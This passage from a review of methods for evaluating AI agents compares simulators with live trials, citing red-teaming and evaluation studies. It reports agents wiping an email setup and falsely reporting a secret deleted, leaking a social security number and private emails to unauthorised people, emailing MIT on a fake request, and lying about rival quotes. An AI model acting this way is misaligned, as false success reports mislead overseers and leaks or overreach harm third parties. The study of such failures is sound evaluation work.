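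In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) limited most of the risk to people who knew about the experiment. They gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and computers, and put them in chat channels with their owners and others. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so with her approval it wiped its local email setup and reported success. The secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the software.

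Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but revealed the number when asked for the full message. The researchers had invented the agent's owner and his personal details, so the leak exposed no real person. In a third case, which involved real correspondence, an agent gave a list of 124 emails to someone with no right to it, then gave him the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

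A simulation could have shown that the agents would hand over private messages, because that needs only a plausible request and a mailbox. It would have been less likely to reveal the failed deletion, because a simulator that invents the results of commands could easily have reported that the email was gone, as the agent did. The real email service provided an independent check on the agent's report.

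People's reactions were also hard to predict. When two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, their owner panicked and shut one down, even though a person had been prompting them every few messages.

These cases show that such failures can happen, which was the study's stated aim, but not how often. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, and their set-up went against the software's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. A careful company would probably see fewer failures, though many people who install such agents at home may be no more careful than the researchers.

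Effects can still escape a contained trial. After the email incident, the agent posted its own account of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password. Human review can prevent some of these effects. At Andon Labs, a customer pretending to have $1 million asked a vending agent to find new language algorithms, and the agent wrote to MIT about licensing them. A human reviewer blocked the email, which spared MIT a pointless inquiry but also meant that nobody learned how the recipient would have reacted.

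### Few trials and short-lived agents

In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about Andon Labs' trials, Petersson (2026) describes the trials' main weakness as the "N equals one" problem. The Stockholm café lost 6,000 (he does not name the currency) in a few months under Google's Gemini, so the company replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT. Results seemed to improve, but Gemini had run the café during the rush of publicity after it opened. With one café and one change of agent, the company can't separate the effect of the model from that of the season or newspaper coverage.

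The new agent made a similar error about its own business. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that they must be the best because the café made no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time.

By the time a trial produces a clear result, the agent may no longer be in use. Gemini's losses are weak evidence about customers' experience under GPT, and Project Vend changed models partway through its second phase. Findings about people may stay true for longer. Customers will probably keep asking for discounts whichever model runs the shop, but a better model may refuse more of these requests.

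Small trials also often miss rare harms. If an agent seriously harms one user in a thousand, a trial with 500 users has about a 61% chance of including no such case (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Even Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the same distance.

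Andon Labs is trying to make real incidents repeatable. On one of its AI-run radio stations, Gemini agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. The company copied the station's history up to the request, put different models in charge and simulated what happened next 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Not playing the song in any of 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

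Petersson reports that agents with a real history are much less likely to notice that they are in a simulation, at least for the first few turns. This matters because, in the fully simulated business, Claude Fable considered refusing a customer's refund because she wasn't real. The copied radio station still has no real audience, so it can show how often a model would play the song, but not how many listeners would be upset or switch off.

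## How can one tell whether a simulator is good enough for a given question?

A simulator can be good enough for one question about an agent and useless for another, so an evaluator has to state the claim first and then test whether the simulator can support it.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot control programs in simulation and on a real robot, in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulation picked the better program in eight of the nine, but its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. A developer could use this simulator to choose between the programs, but not to promise customers a success rate. Even the ranking is less certain than it would be if the eight correct picks had come from different pairs of programs, because every comparison involves the same two.

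A simulator can also match past averages exactly and still miss an improvement in the agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something.

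Suppose developers label each logged conversation by how it ended, then train a simulator to play customers who "will buy" or "will leave". Half of the simulated customers are buyers, as in the log. If a new assistant that always recommends the first item would raise real purchases to 80%, simulated purchases would still stay at 50%, because the label fixes the outcome before the assistant replies. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing simulated customers only by facts from before the conversation, such as having little patience, so that whether they buy depends on what the assistant does.

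*From Plausible to Causal* (2026), on simulated online communities, considers a simulator adequate if it gives roughly the right rate of an outcome both with and without an intervention. Estimating the intervention's effect requires slightly less, because an error that is the same in both rates cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

### Claims in order of difficulty

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies and wants to know how this affects the suppliers. It might make any of these claims, from easiest to hardest:

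1. **Ranking:** version A of the agent pays suppliers more than version B. The simulator can be wrong about both versions as long as it gets their order right.
2. **Direction:** suppliers earn less from the agent than they did from the human buyer. This ranks the agent against its baseline, but errors are less likely to cancel when one side is software and the other is a person.
3. **Size:** suppliers earn 3% less. The remaining error has to be small compared with 3%.
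4. **Distribution:** small suppliers earn 8% less and large ones lose nothing. The simulator has to get the size right for each group, and the logs may contain few small suppliers.
5. **Rare harm:** one order in 5,000 leaves a supplier unable to pay its staff. The logs may contain no such case.

To check the last claim against reality, the company would need data from about 80,000 orders. That many would yield about 16 real cases, enough to measure a rate of one in 5,000 to within about half its value either way.

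This order is only a rule of thumb, because ranking two nearly identical agents can be harder than finding the direction of a large effect. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses a measure that weights each ranking mistake by the real difference in performance. Swapping two robots in the ranking counts far less if they succeed 80% and 81% of the time than if they succeed 80% and 40% of the time.

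Language models tend to overestimate how much people respond to a change, so some researchers use them only to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that such a ranking is coarser than it looks. It might separate the best intervention from the worst but not the third-best from the fourth-best, and only comparison with human data can show how coarse it is.

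### What each test can establish

The easiest check is to compare a simulator's output with logs. This can rule out a crude simulator, but the traffic simulations showed that simulated traffic can resemble the log and still react wrongly to a new path. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem in social science. The resemblance between simulated and real people's answers was only weakly related to how well the simulated answers predicted an intervention's effect. Choosing models or prompts for realism could even make the predictions worse. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments with a total of 20,785 participants.

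How closely a simulation matches the log can also depend on which agent made the logged decisions. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) simulated a new decision system for a company's whole product range, including products that had run under the old system. The simulation matched reality better for products that had run under the new one. Some of that gap is expected, since the two systems make different decisions, but the good match for products on the new system is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for the rest.

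A simulator can react in the right direction even when a discriminator, a model trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones, easily detects it. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. A discriminator told real from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, and even a simple classifier using only words and word pairs reached 92%.

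The team then gave two simulators only conversations with the helpful assistant and had them talk to the confusing one. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A simulator given only written instructions matched people's behavior less closely. This is good evidence that the two simulators got the direction of the change right, but weaker evidence that they got its size right, because a language model judged the frustration and tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants.

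Whether a discriminator detects simulated conversations also depends on which simulators it was trained on. Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator on the instructed simulator's conversations, and it mistook about 96% of another simulator's conversations for human ones.

*ConvApparel* needed people to talk to both assistants. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, found a way to test reactions using only old recordings. They took 89 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, and identified what the programmers had objected to, such as saving a change too early. They then replayed each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. The score was

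share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

where both message counts leave out the opening request. An agent that needs more correction therefore scores lower. If the simulated programmer reacts properly, the agent that avoids the mistakes should usually win.

It won 66.3% of comparisons with the team's own simulator. With an older simulator from the benchmark SWE-Together, it won 55.6%, which was not clearly better than chance. Yet the two simulators' replies were almost equally similar to the real programmers', with scores of 49.1 out of 100 for the team's and 45.9 for the older one. The older simulator can only send messages from the recording, so when the agent did something new, no message fitted, and the simulator mostly told the agent to carry on. The test can expose a simulator that barely reacts, but it doesn't establish how much a real programmer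 would have minded.

The easiest claim about a simulator is that it ranks agents in the right order, and an evaluator can test this directly by comparing its ranking with one from real users. If no such ranking exists, the evaluator can use systems whose relative quality is already clear, an approach that *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes for search engines. For example, a simulator should rank a working agent above a copy that someone has deliberately broken. Passing this test shows that the simulator can detect large differences, but not that it can tell two good agents apart.

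Comparing a simulator's prediction with the result of a past intervention can show whether the simulator gets the direction and size of the effect right. The main danger is that developers tune the simulator until it reproduces results they already know. Fixing the forecasts before anyone sees the outcome, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations, prevents this. But even those forecasts can be checked only against outcomes that someone later measures.

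### Ten deliberate defects

All these tests rely on a score, which may itself miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou and colleagues broke a simulated user in ten ways and checked which scoring methods then gave it lower scores.

For each real session, they wrote a profile of the user and replayed the session twice with the same agent, once with an ordinary simulated user and once with a defective one. They tested measures from three earlier projects: SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users. A project's measures counted as detecting a defect if at least one of them fell reliably.

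| What the defective user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses one agent's errors | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied however well the agent does | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States every requirement at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
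| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Forgets the real user's requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Switches language | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Helps the agent find its bugs | Detected | Detected | Detected |

Together, the three projects detect every defect except favouritism, but each misses at least four. Combining a project's measures into one score can make detection worse. The simulated user that approved broken work usually scored higher than the ordinary one, which came out ahead in only 29% to 37% of pairs. One likely reason is that some measures reward conversations with few complaints, and a user who accepts everything rarely complains.

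This fault can hide an agent's effect on the people it serves. In one replay without any deliberate defect, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, while the other wrote instructions for making them in another program. The simulated user called both results "perfect", though a real customer would have left the second conversation without a logo.

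The team's new set of measures detects all ten defects. It checks whether the simulator ranks agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner. However, the same team designed both the defects and the measures, and some of the measures closely match particular defects. For example, one defect removes the user's requirements, and one measure counts how many remain. A fairer test would use defects designed by another team.

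It is also much easier to detect a defect on average across conversations than to tell which conversations have it. A cut-off on the new measures that lets through 5% of conversations with defects in the individual user lets through only 10% of the ordinary simulated ones. Human reviewers picked out the defective replay 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

Two faults can also cancel each other out. The ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real people, so making them stop too early brought the group closer to real behaviour and raised its score. The new set still detected this defect, but only at the level of individual conversations.

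Zhou and colleagues used these measures for the comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions mentioned earlier. Each score is out of 100.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Behaviour as a group | Match with individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
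| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

None of the simulators is best on every measure. SimulatorArena's simulator put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, compared with about 26 for the Sonnet 5 version, which behaves more like real users. A developer choosing between two agents would want SimulatorArena's simulator, although it still gets about one pair in six wrong. The Sonnet 5 version might suit a developer who wants to know how customers react to errors. The "right" order came from real users' reactions, but the same language model labelled the real and simulated reactions, so the comparison may miss labelling errors that affect both.

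### Simulated trials against real ones

Past A/B tests give a simulator something better to match than a ranking, because each has a measured effect. Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, propose running the same test on simulated customers, which they call a simulated randomised controlled trial. They split its error into two parts:

estimate − true effect = (simulated effect for all customers − true effect) + (estimate − simulated effect for all customers)

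The first bracket is approximation error, which arises because simulated customers don't respond as real ones do. The second is subsampling error, which arises because the evaluator simulates only some of the customers. Simulating a million customers instead of a thousand reduces the subsampling error but not the approximation error. An evaluator could therefore report a narrow margin of error around a wrong estimate.

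A test of the method used 67 past comparisons of marketing banners. For each comparison, a language model simulated 1,000 real customers from profiles of their past behaviour and predicted whether they would click. Each simulated customer saw both banners, which no real customer can do without remembering the first. This made standard errors about 2.4 times smaller, the same reduction as simulating nearly six times as many customers.

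The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6 points. It was much worse at predicting what the company should do, matching the real verdict of launch, harmful or inconclusive 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It also greatly exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect.

Hut and Masoero reduced the exaggeration by first simulating a period before each test, for which they already knew how often the customers had clicked. Suppose 40% of simulated customers click the old banner and 50% click the new one. If a simulated click in the earlier period corresponded to a 3% chance of a real one, and no simulated click to a 1% chance, the corrected rates are 1.8% and 2.0%, so the estimated effect shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.2.

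On 16 of the tests, this correction made the squared error about 77 times smaller. But most of the real effects were small, so always forecasting no effect might also have done well. The paper doesn't report that comparison. For a yes-or-no outcome like a click, the correction can't fix a forecast that gets the direction of the effect wrong, because it shrinks both groups' responses in the same way.

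*Augur*, a PayPal system from September 2026, reads the documents for a planned product or policy change, invents people whom the change would affect, and simulates their posts and replies. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) compared these simulated reactions with real public reactions to 16 past changes. The simulation anticipated 67% to 90% of the concerns that people had raised, depending on which of four language models judged the results.

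The judges did not know which reactions were real, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody counted the simulated concerns that never came up in reality, so a simulator that listed every possible complaint would also score well. The simulator was less impressive at predicting the direction of reactions. It was right in 11 or 12 of the 16 cases, while always predicting opposition would have been right in 11.

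Khedar and colleagues also tested, on 50 cases, whether a simulated reaction helps a model predict how a change turned out. They set a threshold of 6 percentage points for the average improvement beforehand, and reported the result of 5.5 as a failure. GPT-5.2 improved by 20 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 got 4 points worse. Opus was already right 84% of the time from the title alone, perhaps partly because it remembered some of these public events.

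Amazon's evidence is stronger for claims about effects because it comes from more cases, each with a randomised trial. It supports rough screening for the direction of effects among similar banners, but not a launch decision or a claim about harm to others. *Augur* gives a company a useful list of complaints to investigate, but no reliable estimate of how many people would make them.

### Checks on robustness

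A result from only one group of simulated people may reflect how the group was built. Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021 for agents that learn, addressed this by placing agents among populations they hadn't trained with. A company can do the same by asking separate teams to build simulated suppliers from different models and data. If prices fall by 3% in one population, fall by 4% in another and rise by 1% in a third, the company can't yet say whether its agent lowers or raises prices. Agreement among the populations is reassuring, but they may share an error if their models learned from similar text.

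Prompts also need checking. On 11 of Augur's cases, one model's accuracy rose from 0% to 73% when only its instructions changed, mainly because it had been giving answers outside the five permitted actions. Runs need to be repeated too. Opus scored 68% in one session and 80% in another under nominally identical conditions, a larger gap than the 5.5-point improvement the experiment was trying to measure.

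An agent that does nothing is a useful control. The evaluator compares a simulation run that has a purchasing agent that never contacts anyone with a run that has no agent. Suppliers have nothing to react to, so any consistent difference in their prices comes from the simulator. For example, they might charge less because their instructions mention an AI buyer. Hut and Masoero's correction step contains a similar control, in which both groups of simulated customers see the old banner, so the true effect is zero.

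An evaluator can also run a control agent with a known bad effect, such as one that cancels every third order after the supplier has shipped it. If the simulated suppliers keep offering it the same terms, the evaluator shouldn't trust them to reveal subtler harm.

### Choosing tests for a purchasing agent

The company with the purchasing agent doesn't need one simulator that answers every question. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose choosing separately for each human role between a real person, a recording, fixed rules and an AI stand-in. They stress that these options are "not a realism ladder", because the right choice depends on what the test has to show. The paper illustrates its method with invented examples and reports no experimental results, but the principle helps to keep costs down.

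| Suspected effect | Cheapest environment that could reveal it | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders without a manager's approval | A copy of the ordering system, with fixed rules for approvals | How often it skips approval in these tasks |
| It lies to suppliers about rival quotes | Old negotiations, with the agent writing the next message | The rate of false claims |
| It favours whoever quotes first | The same recorded quotes in shuffled order | The direction and size of the bias |
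| It pushes suppliers into lower prices | Several populations of simulated suppliers | A ranking of versions, and perhaps direction |
| Suppliers learn to exploit it | Repeated simulation with suppliers that remember | That exploitation is possible |
| Other buyers pay more | A live trial that varies the agent's share of purchases between regions | The direction and size of the spillover |
| A cancelled order ruins a small supplier | Scenarios written to provoke it, then monitoring of real orders | That the agent would cancel, but not how often a supplier fails |

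The first three tests need no model of how a supplier thinks. To test for lies, the evaluator compares the agent's message with the quotes it had received. To test for bias, the evaluator shows the agent the same five quotes in every order and counts how often it picks the one listed first. A simulated supplier would add work to both tests and could introduce errors.

Prices are different, because they depend on how suppliers respond. Simulated suppliers can help the company discard the harshest version of the agent, but the size of the effect needs a live trial. Suppose prices for similar orders vary with a standard deviation of 12%. Comparing 288 orders by the agent with 288 by the human buyer gives a standard error of

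12 × √(1/288 + 1/288) = 1 percentage point

That is enough to detect a 3% fall in most cases. But a supplier might recover the agent's discount by charging the human buyer more, which is the kind of interference described earlier. Assigning each supplier to either the agent or the human buyer avoids this but requires more orders.

The company should run the cheap tests first, since their results may make the expensive ones unnecessary for now. If the agent invents a rival quote in one message out of 20, the company has reason to fix the agent whether or not suppliers believe the lie.
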